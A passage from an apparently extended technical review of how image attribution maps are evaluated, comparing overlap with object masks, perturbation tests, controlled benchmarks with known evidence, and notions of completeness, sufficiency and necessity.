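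Accuracy alone would not have shown this. A language model that received only the question scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, outscoring two of the systems that received the X-ray. On the 452 questions that asked only about findings that were present, it scored 91.8% because it usually answered "yes".

For a model like LLaVA-Med-7B, a heatmap centred on the heart would explain nothing about the answer, however well it matched the radiologist's outline. The swaps don't show which part of the X-ray a model uses, but they show whether its answer depends on the X-ray at all. They also avoid a common problem with occlusion, because every replacement is a real X-ray.

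### Raising overlap by training

Researchers can also raise overlap by changing the classifier instead of the attribution method. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, did this with Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. During training, this method makes a flipped or cropped copy of each brain scan. The loss falls when the copy's Grad-CAM map matches the original's map, flipped or cropped the same way, and when the two maps differ from those of other scans. The method doesn't use tumour outlines.

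The dataset has 3,064 scans from 233 patients and covers three types of tumour. Akter and colleagues trained networks with and without the extra loss and averaged the results over five divisions of the patients. IROF, in the last row, removes whole regions of similar pixels in order of importance.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
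| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Overlap rose on both measures and for all three tumour types. Insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same, but the differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between the five divisions. Akter and colleagues used one random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. The study shows that overlap can clearly improve without a clear gain on perturbation tests, but it is too small to show that correctness stayed the same.

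Insertion and deletion scores may also depend on which tumour type the network predicts by default. With ordinary training, meningioma scored 0.96 on insertion and 0.69 on deletion, while pituitary tumours scored 0.43 and 0.07. The network probably predicts meningioma when very little of the image is visible, which would raise both scores for that type regardless of the map. Consistency training lowered meningioma's deletion score to 0.41, but some of that apparent improvement could come from a change in the default prediction.

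As with pretraining on the pet photographs, the higher overlap does not show what changed. The network may now rely more on the tumour, or it may still rely on other cues while its gradients produce maps that fall on the tumour. The second possibility matters because earlier studies predicted tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy in the chosen slice.

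Comparing the effect of hiding the tumour with that of hiding an area of the same size elsewhere would help to separate these explanations. If consistency training had made the network rely more on the tumour, the gap between the two effects should grow. This test needs no heatmap. Sadanandan and Behzadan used it on CheXagent, a specialist chest X-ray model. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the radiologist's box had a clearly larger effect than hiding a random area, but on PadChest it did not, so evidence that a model relies on the marked area can vary between datasets.

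### Maps that do well on both kinds of score

The best evidence of agreement comes from methods that optimise deletion and insertion scores directly. In April 2026, Schinagl and colleagues compared object masks with the maps from a network they had trained on these two tests, without using any masks. A competing method, MDA, optimises the same two scores separately for each photograph. The table compares four methods on the same transformer.

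| Method | Mask IoU | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.702 | 0.594 | 0.197 |
| Schinagl and colleagues | 0.667 | 0.565 | 0.147 |
| TIS | 0.586 | 0.609 | 0.170 |
| ViT-CX | 0.535 | 0.560 | 0.198 |

The two methods that optimise perturbation scores have the highest IoU by a wide margin, and ViT-CX ranks last on every measure. The rankings agree less on the other three methods. TIS is third on IoU but first on insertion, and MDA is first on IoU but third on deletion. The overlap and perturbation scores also come from different sets of photographs.

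Part of the overlap may come from DINOv3, a large, separately trained vision network inside the network that draws Schinagl and colleagues' maps. Its detailed image features could help trace outlines. DINOv3 cannot explain MDA's result, because MDA searches for the best order of patches using the classifier itself. The likelier explanation is that this classifier relies mostly on objects, so optimising perturbation scores tends to favour them.

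When the classifier relies on something other than the object, highlighting the object and explaining the classifier should become different goals, as one of their demonstrations suggests. They trained a classifier further on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. The map-drawing network had learned from the original classifier, and at first it highlighted ordinary features of the class. After a few rounds of adjustment using the new classifier's responses, it highlighted the circle. Its overlap with the sunglasses would fall even though the map was becoming more correct.

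### Unfamiliar images and unreliable tests

A common reply to unfavourable perturbation results is that the classifier's output may change because a photograph full of grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, not because evidence was removed. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 and proposed removing the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and retraining the network. The new network has been trained on such images, but it may learn to use evidence that the original ignored.

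Lotfinia and colleagues' results are an extreme example of this difficulty. When they replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, three of the systems that used images said "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present. Because replacing the image pushed these models towards "no", questions whose correct answer was "yes" would seem to depend much more on the image than questions whose correct answer was "no".

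Hiding pixels can also leave information behind. A grey hole in the shape of a bird still suggests a bird, so ROAD fills the hole from its surroundings to make the shape harder to see. In Vandersmissen and Oramas' tests, ROAD agreed fairly well with ordinary deletion, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.93. Different ways of replacing pixels also ranked the maps similarly. Sadanandan and Behzadan found no positive correlation for their models, whichever fill they used. The choice of fill introduces error, but it seems unlikely to explain every disagreement.

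The smoothness of a map may matter more. Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the SmoothGrad maps, which adds no information about the classifier. The ROAD score improved from 0.447, the worst of the eight methods, to 0.185, better than all but two. Insertion improved from 0.387 to 0.565, while the pointing game score hardly changed. Comparing a finely detailed map with a smooth one may therefore measure the effect of smoothness.

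A reliable test should at least rank methods similarly from one image to the next. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues proposed checking this with techniques from psychology, where researchers also have to judge tests without knowing the true answer. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the idea to scores that measure where attribution falls in a mosaic of four photographs. They ranked the attribution methods on each mosaic, treating each mosaic as a separate rater.

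For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, agreement between mosaics on the share of positive attribution in the correct photographs was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the smaller VGG11, it was below 0.6. But the methods usually ranked differently under different scores, even when each score was fairly consistent from mosaic to mosaic, so consistency is not enough to decide which of two conflicting scores is right. Fresz and colleagues did not examine deletion or insertion, so their figures are not direct evidence about those tests.

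### Interpreting a disagreement

Two imperfect measures can correlate weakly even if both reflect correctness. Suppose overlap has a correlation of $a$ with correctness, a perturbation test has a correlation of $b$, and their errors are unrelated. In a simple linear model, the two measures then have a correlation of $ab$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.3, that correlation is only 0.09, which is about the strongest that Vandersmissen and Oramas found between the pointing game and deletion on photographs.

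A weak correlation is therefore much stronger evidence against overlap scores if the perturbation test is known to be good. If $b$ were 0.9, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that $a$ was only 0.1. Under the same assumptions, a truly negative correlation would mean that one of the measures is misleading. But the errors may well be related, because smoothness and sparsity affect many scores, sometimes in opposite directions.

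Even so, a weak correlation is enough to reject the common practice of reporting overlap in place of a perturbation test, because a reader could not predict one score from the other, whatever the cause of the disagreement.

A disagreement about a particular method can be more informative if both tests use the same model and images, and each has its own control. Suppose a map beats the position controls on overlap, but removing its highest-ranked pixels has no more effect than removing random ones. Researchers can then hide the whole object and, separately, an equally large area of background. If hiding the object has no more effect than hiding the background, the classifier may rely on something else, or may have enough evidence elsewhere to keep its answer. If hiding the object has a large effect, the map has probably found the right object but ranked its parts badly. Repeating the comparison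 with different fills, and with maps blurred to the same smoothness, would show whether the perturbation test itself was the problem.

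## Tests in which the location of the evidence is known

With ordinary photographs, it is hard to say why a map does well on one test and badly on another, because nobody knows where the classifier's evidence was. Researchers can partly solve this problem by designing the images or the network so that only certain regions could have affected the answer. An overlap score then compares the map with those regions.

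### Grids of photographs

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, tiled nine photographs of different classes into a 3 by 3 grid and gave the whole grid to a classifier. For each class, they computed the share of the map's positive attribution that fell in that class's cell. This is relevance mass accuracy with a cell in place of the mask. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 1/9, or $1/n^2$ for an $n$ by $n$ grid.

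The grid test can be run without object outlines. It also doesn't penalise a map for highlighting the background around an object, because both are in the same cell. If the classifier recognised the wading bird by the reeds, a map that highlights the reeds still highlights the correct cell.

Another advantage is that knowing where objects usually appear no longer helps a method score well. If a method draws the same map for every class, its scores for the nine cells add up to 1 and so average 1/9, whether the map is a centred blob or a flawless outline of all nine objects. To do better, the method has to draw different maps for different classes. A separate object detector could also do this, so a high score doesn't prove that the map describes the classifier being tested.

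Böhle and colleagues used the grids to test CoDA-Nets, networks whose output is an exact sum of pixel contributions. Maps of those contributions outscored every other method they tried on the same networks, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

The test assumes that no cell contains evidence for another cell's class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid where this assumption fails. The grid contains two kinds of dog, and the network classifies each photograph correctly when it is shown alone. In the grid, however, the dog at the lower right affects the score for the dog at the upper left. A map that highlights both dogs scores lower, although it may be right.

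### Cutting the connections between cells

Rao and colleagues therefore changed the network. In the ordinary grid pointing game, or GridPG, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, and the network combines the results from all positions into one score per class. In the strictest version, DiFull, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell has its own final classification step. In DiPart, which lies between the two, each cell has its own final step, but the convolutional layers still process the whole grid, so features near a border can depend on pixels from the next cell.

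| Setting | Convolutional layers process | Final step uses | Attribution to another cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridPG | the whole grid | all cells | may be correct |
| DiPart | the whole grid | one cell | may be correct, mainly near the border |
| DiFull | each cell separately | one cell | always wrong |

In DiFull, the score for the class in cell 1 depends only on the photograph in that cell, so $f_c(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=g_c(x_1)$. Any importance a map assigns to the other three photographs is therefore an error. In GridPG, Rao and colleagues could only make influence from the other photographs unlikely, by choosing photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) keeps all three settings and describes DiPart as more natural than DiFull, but with only partial control over the information.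 In practice, DiPart and DiFull gave very similar results.

The experiments used 2 by 2 grids and two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. For DiFull and DiPart, Rao and colleagues put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. Only the photograph at the upper left can affect the upper-left score, so this arrangement reveals whether a method highlights features of the class even where they cannot affect that score.

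Grad-CAM located the right cells well in GridPG, but in DiFull it wrongly highlighted both photographs of the class, because it gives each feature map a single weight for all positions. If a feature map responds to dogs' ears and the ears at the upper left raised the score, Grad-CAM also highlights the ears at the lower right. Layer-CAM weights each position separately and avoided the error.

Gradient methods showed nearly the opposite pattern. When Rao and colleagues traced the attribution back to the pixels in GridPG, positive values were almost as common outside the correct cell as inside it. The same methods were nearly perfect in DiFull, but that success is close to automatic because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. It is therefore little evidence of how well these methods explain the connected photograph. Sliding-window occlusion has the same advantage. RISE did poorly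 in all settings because it credits pixels in an irrelevant cell whenever a random mask leaves them visible together with relevant ones.

Grad-CAM led in GridPG partly because it explained less of the network. It normally traces the output back only to the last convolutional layer, whereas gradient methods trace it back to the pixels. Integrated Gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to that layer.

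Smoothing also closed the gap on VGG11, where Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM after Rao and colleagues blurred its pixel maps with a window slightly wider than a cell. The gain may be more than cosmetic, because the score counts only positive values and blurring first lets neighbouring positive and negative values cancel. But the benefit depends on the network. Blurring helped a related method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that ResNet18's batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, was the cause, and the benefit did disappear when they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation.

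Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot test the values within the right cell. It can prove that a map is wrong, but a score of 1 doesn't show that a map is right, because a map that highlighted a few arbitrary pixels in that cell would also score 1.

### Questions about computer-generated scenes

A test can be more selective if the task determines which object matters. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek give a network a computer-generated picture of three to ten geometric objects and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The map should highlight that sphere. Another question about the same picture may concern a different object, so outlining every object is a poor strategy.

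The dataset has 39,761 of these simple questions, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly. The table gives average scores for correct answers. Large targets are those covering more than 1,000 of the picture's 16,384 pixels.

| Method | Mass on target | Rank accuracy on target | Mass on large targets | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
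| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The last column is in effect a test of binary object localisation, and Integrated Gradients scores highest on it by a narrow margin. When the mask covers only the object in question, relevance propagation leads by 0.14, a difference that a mask of all the objects would have hidden.

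Arras and colleagues obtained these scores by trying several variants of each method and keeping whichever scored best on the same questions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with the usual black image. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. Someone who used either method without knowing where the evidence was could not tune it this way.

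Scoring against the mask also assumes that the network's evidence lies inside it. A sphere's shadow is outside the mask, yet it could help the network recognise the shape. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with questions about colour alone, for which the answer should be visible only on the object. The scores hardly changed, and they took this as confirmation that the network uses the target object. The check is partly circular, since it relies on the methods under test. The network may also need information from other objects to identify the one the question refers to.

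Complex questions involve comparisons or relations between objects, and Arras and colleagues concede that there is no unique way to define which objects are relevant, so they made several masks for each question. Relevance propagation's mass ranged from 0.82 on the narrowest mask to 0.91 on the widest mask that still depended on the question.

The ranking differs from the results of the 2018 randomisation tests, in which guided backpropagation did badly and Grad-CAM did well. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network's weights is too unlike explaining a real prediction. Their figures suggest that guided backpropagation does more than trace edges, because about four fifths of the mass it put on objects fell on the right one. The two results are compatible, since a map can favour the right object and still change too little when the network changes.

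### Pasted objects and paired classifiers

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained two classifiers on the same images, one to name the objects and the other to name the scenes. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 images made by pasting objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object class appears in every scene class.

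They then checked that the two classifiers relied on different parts of the images. Removing the object cut the object classifier's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is chance level, while the scene classifier's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they kept the object and replaced the scene with grey, the scene classifier's accuracy fell to 9.8%.

The model contrast score tests whether a map depends on the model. It is the average attribution on the object for the object classifier, minus the average for the scene classifier. A method that only finds objects draws the same map for both classifiers, so it scores zero even if it outlines the dog accurately. Grad-CAM scored highest among the methods that draw maps. TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept such as "dog" without drawing a map, scored slightly higher.

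Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was by training scene classifiers on data in which dogs appeared in anywhere from one to all ten scene classes. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When they appeared in every class, removing the dog lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect on accuracy, but guided backpropagation's attribution hardly changed and still showed the dog's edges.

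Two further tests measured false positives. In the first, the scene classifier's map should give the pasted object less importance than the scenery it covered. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best. In the second, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until it barely affected the classifier's output. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients still gave the dog's area much more importance than it had before the dog was added, in over 80% of the images.

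All these scores are relative, so they can't show whether the maps assign the right amount of importance to the dog. They also depend on how the maps are scaled, because Yang and Kim normalised each map to between 0 and 1 before averaging its values over the object.

Li and colleagues later extended BAM to more objects and scenes. No method performed best on every measure across that dataset and their other tests.

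### Birds with removable parts

In all the tests so far, a map gets credit for highlighting the right region, even if it gives the most weight to the wrong parts of that region. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) also tests whether a map ranks parts in the right order of importance. Its images show 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A computer can redraw any bird without one of these parts. The training images also included birds with missing parts, so the network is familiar with such birds. This avoids one of the main objections to perturbation tests on photographs.

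Hesse and colleagues remove each part in turn and record how far the model's score for the bird's species falls. They rank the parts by this fall and by the map's total attribution on each part, then compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings. The correctness score is $(1+\rho)/2$, averaged over the test images, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. The part outlines only divide the image into regions here, and the fall in the model's score determines each region's importance.

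The study tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and also scored completeness and whether maps for different species highlight the right parts. BagNet, a network that classifies small patches and adds up the results, had the best overall average, and Chefer and colleagues' transformer method came second. Integrated Gradients had the best average among the methods that work with any network.

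Every method was weak on correctness. The maps tended to highlight the important areas but did not reliably show which mattered more. A map can therefore score well on localisation and still explain the decision poorly, even when the evidence is on the bird. Hesse and colleagues offer another explanation, that one number per region may be too simple a summary of what the network does.

The measured order is also limited because removing one part at a time treats the parts as independent, although a beak may matter only when the tail is missing. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are used, so a few parts may be enough to identify a species. If the network has learned to exploit this, removing any single part may barely change its score, and the correlation will then compare the map with an order based on tiny differences.

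### Planted cues

FunnyBirds requires a new set of images, whereas *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) alters existing datasets. Suppose somebody relabels every bird photograph A or B by tossing a coin. Nothing in the original photographs predicts the new labels, so a classifier can be right about unseen photographs only half the time. If every photograph labelled A also gets a small white mark, and the classifier then reaches 95% accuracy, it must be using the mark, and we know this without inspecting a map.

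Zhou, Booth and colleagues found shortcomings in attribution maps, attention weights and the text excerpts that some language models select as reasons. Their design is a stronger test than comparison with an object mask because the model could not have reached its accuracy without using the known evidence. It works less well for photographs labelled B in the coin example, where the evidence is the absence of a mark and no particular pixel is clearly the right one to highlight.

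A map can also highlight a planted cue without helping anyone to discover it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also from 2022, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models that demonstrably relied on planted artefacts and tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues such as a blurred background, which has no distinct shape. Some attribution maps also seemed to show reliance on an artefact in models that did not use it. An overlap score with the planted region would miss both problems, because whoever computes it already knows where the cue is and which models use it.

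### When the model uses something else

A model might not use all of a planted cue, or might not use it for every class. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) about networks that classify graphs, which are sets of linked points such as the atoms of a molecule. Benchmarks for these networks often add a small pattern to each graph and treat it as the correct explanation.

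If graphs of class A contain a ring and graphs of class B contain a star, a network can reach perfect accuracy by detecting the ring and predicting B whenever it is absent. A map that highlights the star would then match the benchmark's answer even though the network doesn't use the star. Redundant evidence causes a similar problem, because a network may need only part of the planted pattern to classify a graph correctly.

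High accuracy doesn't rule out either possibility, but changing the evidence can. If the network still predicts "B" once the star is gone, it wasn't using the star. Yang and Kim run this kind of check by removing objects and scenes, and FunnyBirds measures the effect separately for every image. DiFull doesn't need the check for its narrower claim, because its construction rules out any influence from the other cells.

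### Suppressor variables

Another difficulty would remain even if everyone knew exactly how the model worked. A suppressor variable is an input that helps a model predict the label although it has no association with the label on its own. Suppose the label $z$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and two patches of an image have the brightness

$$x_1=z+n,\qquad x_2=n,$$

where $n$ is the lighting, which varies from picture to picture independently of the label. The first patch mixes the signal with the lighting, and the second contains only the lighting. The classifier $f=x_1-x_2$ subtracts the lighting and recovers the label every time.

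The second patch alone predicts the label no better than chance, but the classifier relies on it. If the lighting follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, replacing $x_2$ with its average lowers the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 84%.

In *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables* (2022), Wilming, Budding and colleagues count attribution to such a patch as an error because they want highlighted features to be statistically associated with the label. Clark, Wilming and Haufe took the same view in *XAI-TRIS*, a set of small images containing shapes like Tetris pieces. In some versions, neighbouring background pixels are correlated, so a model can use the background to help cancel noise on the shape. Popular attribution methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors.

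Their worry about users is reasonable, since a doctor who saw the second patch highlighted on a scan would probably conclude that it had something to do with the disease. But if a correct map is one that shows what the model relied on, a map that leaves out the patch is wrong. A benchmark that marks only label-related pixels as correct would penalise accurate maps of any model that uses suppressors. Better masks won't settle this dispute, because it is about what a highlighted pixel should mean.

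Suppressors could affect other benchmarks too. The lighting varies in the CLEVR-XAI pictures, so a network might use the grey surface to judge the colour of a sphere. A map that highlighted the surface could then be correct, even though the surface alone would not predict the colour.

### From artificial images to photographs

Even a sound test on simple images may rank methods differently from a test on photographs, and the controlled tests also rank methods differently from one another. Grad-CAM had the lowest mass on CLEVR-XAI but the highest contrast of any map on BAM. Guided backpropagation scored fairly well on CLEVR-XAI and almost perfectly in DiFull, but on BAM it barely distinguished an object classifier from a scene classifier.

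Part of the conflict comes from the size of the evidence. BAM's pasted objects are scaled to between a third and a half of the scene, while many CLEVR-XAI targets are tiny compared with the cells of Grad-CAM's grid. On large CLEVR-XAI targets, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55, not far below guided backpropagation's 0.63. The network also matters, since the order of the methods in FunnyBirds changed from one network to another. RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input were among the methods that changed position.

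Yang and Kim concede that good results on BAM do not guarantee correct maps for real photographs. They argue that BAM is an easier test, and that a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones. This is a fair reason to distrust a method whose maps hardly differ between classifiers that use different evidence. The argument is less convincing when the artificial images cause the failure. For example, Grad-CAM's trouble with small spheres is weak evidence of how it would perform on photographs in which the animal fills half the frame.

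When Hesse and colleagues added real backgrounds and textured parts to their birds, the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They also point out that several of their findings match earlier work, and conclude that the findings seem to translate well to real data. This agreement is encouraging, but it is a weak test because earlier studies disagree about which methods are best. They recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images.

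In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks still reach incompatible conclusions about which explanation method is most faithful. Schinagl and colleagues planted a white circle beside sunglasses in real photographs in 2026 and showed that an explanation map can follow a known cue, but a test with a single cue cannot establish a general ranking of methods.

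Since the rankings depend on the network and on the size of the evidence, a test is more relevant the more closely it matches the intended use. A hospital that wants to check an X-ray classifier with attribution maps could plant cues the size of real findings in its own X-rays and retrain the same type of network on them. The retrained network would still differ from the one in use, so a method that passed could fail on evidence fainter or more spread out than the planted cues.

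## Completeness: covering the object and covering the evidence

A map with a perfect score in DiFull can still leave out most of the evidence. Segmentation scores may catch more of these omissions, because a map must cover the whole mask to reach an IoU of 1. However, the mask marks the object, and the classifier's evidence may fill only part of it or extend beyond it. "Completeness" can therefore mean covering the object or covering the evidence, and a third meaning concerns only the sum of the attributions.

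### A classifier that uses only the head

Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its head alone, and the head fills 20% of the bird's mask. The table compares four maps that each mark a plain area.

| Marked area | IoU with the bird's mask | Share of the evidence covered | Share of the marked area that is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |
| Half of the head | 0.10 | 50% | 100% |
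| Whole bird | 1.00 | 100% | 20% |
| Whole bird except the head | 0.80 | 0% | 0% |

The map of the head marks all of the evidence and nothing else, but its IoU is only 0.20. The map of the whole bird has an IoU of 1, although four fifths of what it marks is not evidence. A map that misses the evidence entirely has an IoU of 0.80. The pointing game and relevance mass accuracy give all four maps the same score, because everything the maps mark lies on the bird.

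A very high IoU guarantees some coverage of the evidence if all the evidence lies on the object. Suppose the classifier relies on a bird's head, which makes up 20% of the bird. A map that stays inside the mask and covers 90% of it must include at least half of the head, but one that covers 80% could miss the head entirely. If the classifier also uses the reeds around the bird, even a map with an IoU of 1 leaves out that evidence.

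### Attributions that add up

The third meaning is the summation rule. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients and proved that it satisfies this rule, which they call completeness:

$$\sum_{i}\phi_i=F(x)-F(x').$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution to pixel $i$, and $F(x)$ and $F(x')$ are the network's outputs for the photograph and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the rule as a sanity check that the attributions are reasonably comprehensive. They consider it most valuable when the size of the output matters, as when a model estimates insurance premiums.

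Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output, but it doesn't determine how to divide that change among the inputs. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1,x_2)$. As the inputs rise from a baseline of $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between these points, where $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so it gives $x_1$ all the credit and the attributions are $(1,0)$. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could change. The output rises only when the last input changes, and each input is last in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of them seems somewhat subjective.

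Changing the baseline can also change how Integrated Gradients divides credit between features, even when the total stays the same. Sarpong and Commey use $f=x_1x_2$ with the input $(1,1)$. A baseline of $(0,0)$ gives attributions of $(1/2,1/2)$, while a baseline of $(1,0)$ gives $(0,1)$, because only $x_2$ differs between that baseline and the input.

Theorists therefore need further conditions to single out one method, and these can be hard to get right. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims have counterexamples. One of its replacement characterizations combines the sum rule with three other conditions, including that an input the function ignores gets no credit.

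A segmentation score cannot test the sum rule. Halving every value in a map breaks the rule but leaves the map's IoU unchanged if the threshold is a fraction of the maximum. Shuffling the values among the pixels preserves the sum but may greatly reduce the overlap. Even a map that leaves out all the evidence can satisfy the rule. If the reeds raise the model's score by 0.4 and something else in the picture lowers it by 0.4, the contributions sum to zero, as do the values in an empty map.

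### Sufficient regions and necessary regions

A more direct check is to run the classifier on the marked region alone, and then on the photograph with that region removed. The region is sufficient if the classifier gives the same output from it alone, and necessary if removing it changes the output.

When evidence is redundant, part of it can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a classifier outputs "car" whenever at least one of two wheels is visible. One wheel is then sufficient but not necessary, because the other would produce the same output. The two wheels together are both sufficient and necessary. If the classifier required both wheels, each would be necessary but not sufficient on its own.

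A complete map for the first classifier should show both wheels. If a map shows only one, a sufficiency test would miss the omission because that wheel alone produces "car", but removing the marked wheel would reveal it because the classifier would still answer "car".

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives exact definitions. Let $f_S(x)$ be the model's average output when the pixels in $S$ keep their values and random values replace the rest. Let $\bar S$ be all the other pixels, and let $f_\emptyset(x)$ be the average output when random values replace every pixel. Using the ordinary difference between outputs, $S$ is sufficient to within $\epsilon$ if

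$$|f(x)-f_S(x)|\le\epsilon,$$

and necessary to within $\epsilon$ if

$$|f_{\bar S}(x)-f_\emptyset(x)|\le\epsilon.$$

The necessity condition requires the output without $S$ to be about what the model gives when it has no information, so a change of output alone is not enough. The whole photograph passes both tests, so the search must limit the region's size. Within that limit, the paper's method minimises a weighted average of the two differences.

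The paper applied this to a network that detects bleeding in CT scans of the brain, and the results resemble the two wheels. In the scans it shows, the sufficient region marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary region included at least part of every haemorrhage. The necessary region would therefore score higher against a radiologist's mask of all the bleeding, although the smaller sufficient region correctly shows what is enough for the network's answer.

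In one scan, masking the necessary region lowered the output only to about 0.64, the network's output for an average image. So a region can be "necessary" here even if masking it does not make the network classify the brain as healthy.

On 20 scans, the paper also tested existing attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. Many found small sufficient regions, but none found necessary ones. The comparison favours the paper's own method because that method optimises the quantities used for scoring. Still, the result suggests that a map may look adequate in an insertion test while leaving out evidence that the model could use instead.

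The difference appears in photographs too. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) compares the smallest region that allows a confident classification with the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In a photograph of a seal, parts of the face with whiskers were enough for more than 90% confidence, but a much larger region had to be removed to prevent a confident classification.

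Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a region complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller part of it is both. They approximate such regions by ranking the pixels and adding them one by one. At each step, they run the classifier on the chosen pixels alone and on the rest of the image. Across three networks and three datasets, regions sufficient for the original class averaged about 4% of the image, while regions that also matched the original confidence averaged about 53%.

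The 53% probably overstates how much evidence the classifiers needed, because the confidence had to match to four decimal places. But the amount of evidence still depends on whether an explanation has to account for the class alone or also for the classifier's confidence, while an object mask has the same area in both cases.

Adding more of the photograph to a sufficient set of pixels can also make it insufficient. In one example, a classifier answered "ladybug" from a small set of pixels, but answered with a kind of newt when a few more pixels from the same photograph were added. Given the whole photograph, it answered "ladybug" again. Enlarging a map therefore does not guarantee that it stays sufficient, even if every added pixel lies on the object.

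### What a single-object mask leaves out

Context is the most obvious evidence that an object mask leaves out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients highlights pixels on the leaf as well as the insect.

Context can also be very close to the object. The 2024 paper on sufficient and necessary explanations found that, for a network that detects smiles, the sufficient regions covered only the mouth. When a generator kept the rest of the face and filled in the mouth, the new faces still smiled and the network's answer stayed the same. The necessary regions also included the dimples and eyes. Scoring against a mask of the mouth would count the dimples and eyes as errors, while scoring against a mask of the face would make a map of the mouth look badly incomplete.

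A photograph's label may also depend on several objects. A bridge scene might include a river and trees, and a mask of the bridge cannot show which of these objects, including the bridge, the classifier used.

Finally, some of the evidence may count against the answer. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that a network classified as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. When the network received only the region that was sufficient and necessary for "washbasin", its confidence rose to 0.757, so some of the remaining pixels must have lowered it. Yet when the network received only the pixels that brought the confidence back down to 0.6, it classified them as a washbasin too. Whether a pixel supports or opposes an answer can therefore depend on which other pixels are visible.

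### Negative attribution and Dual-Polarity Precision

Most overlap scores ignore evidence against a class. Researchers often square the attributions first, which makes negative values look like support, or set negative values to zero. Cedro and Chlebus, whose comparison of model sizes used two localisation scores, designed one of them to keep the sign. With $s_p^+=\max(s_p,0)$ for the positive part of the map and $s_p^-=\max(-s_p,0)$ for the negative part, Dual-Polarity Precision is

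$$\mathrm{DPP}=\frac12\left[\frac{\sum_{p\in O}s_p^+}{\sum_p s_p^+}+\frac{\sum_{p\notin O}s_p^-}{\sum_p s_p^-}\right].$$

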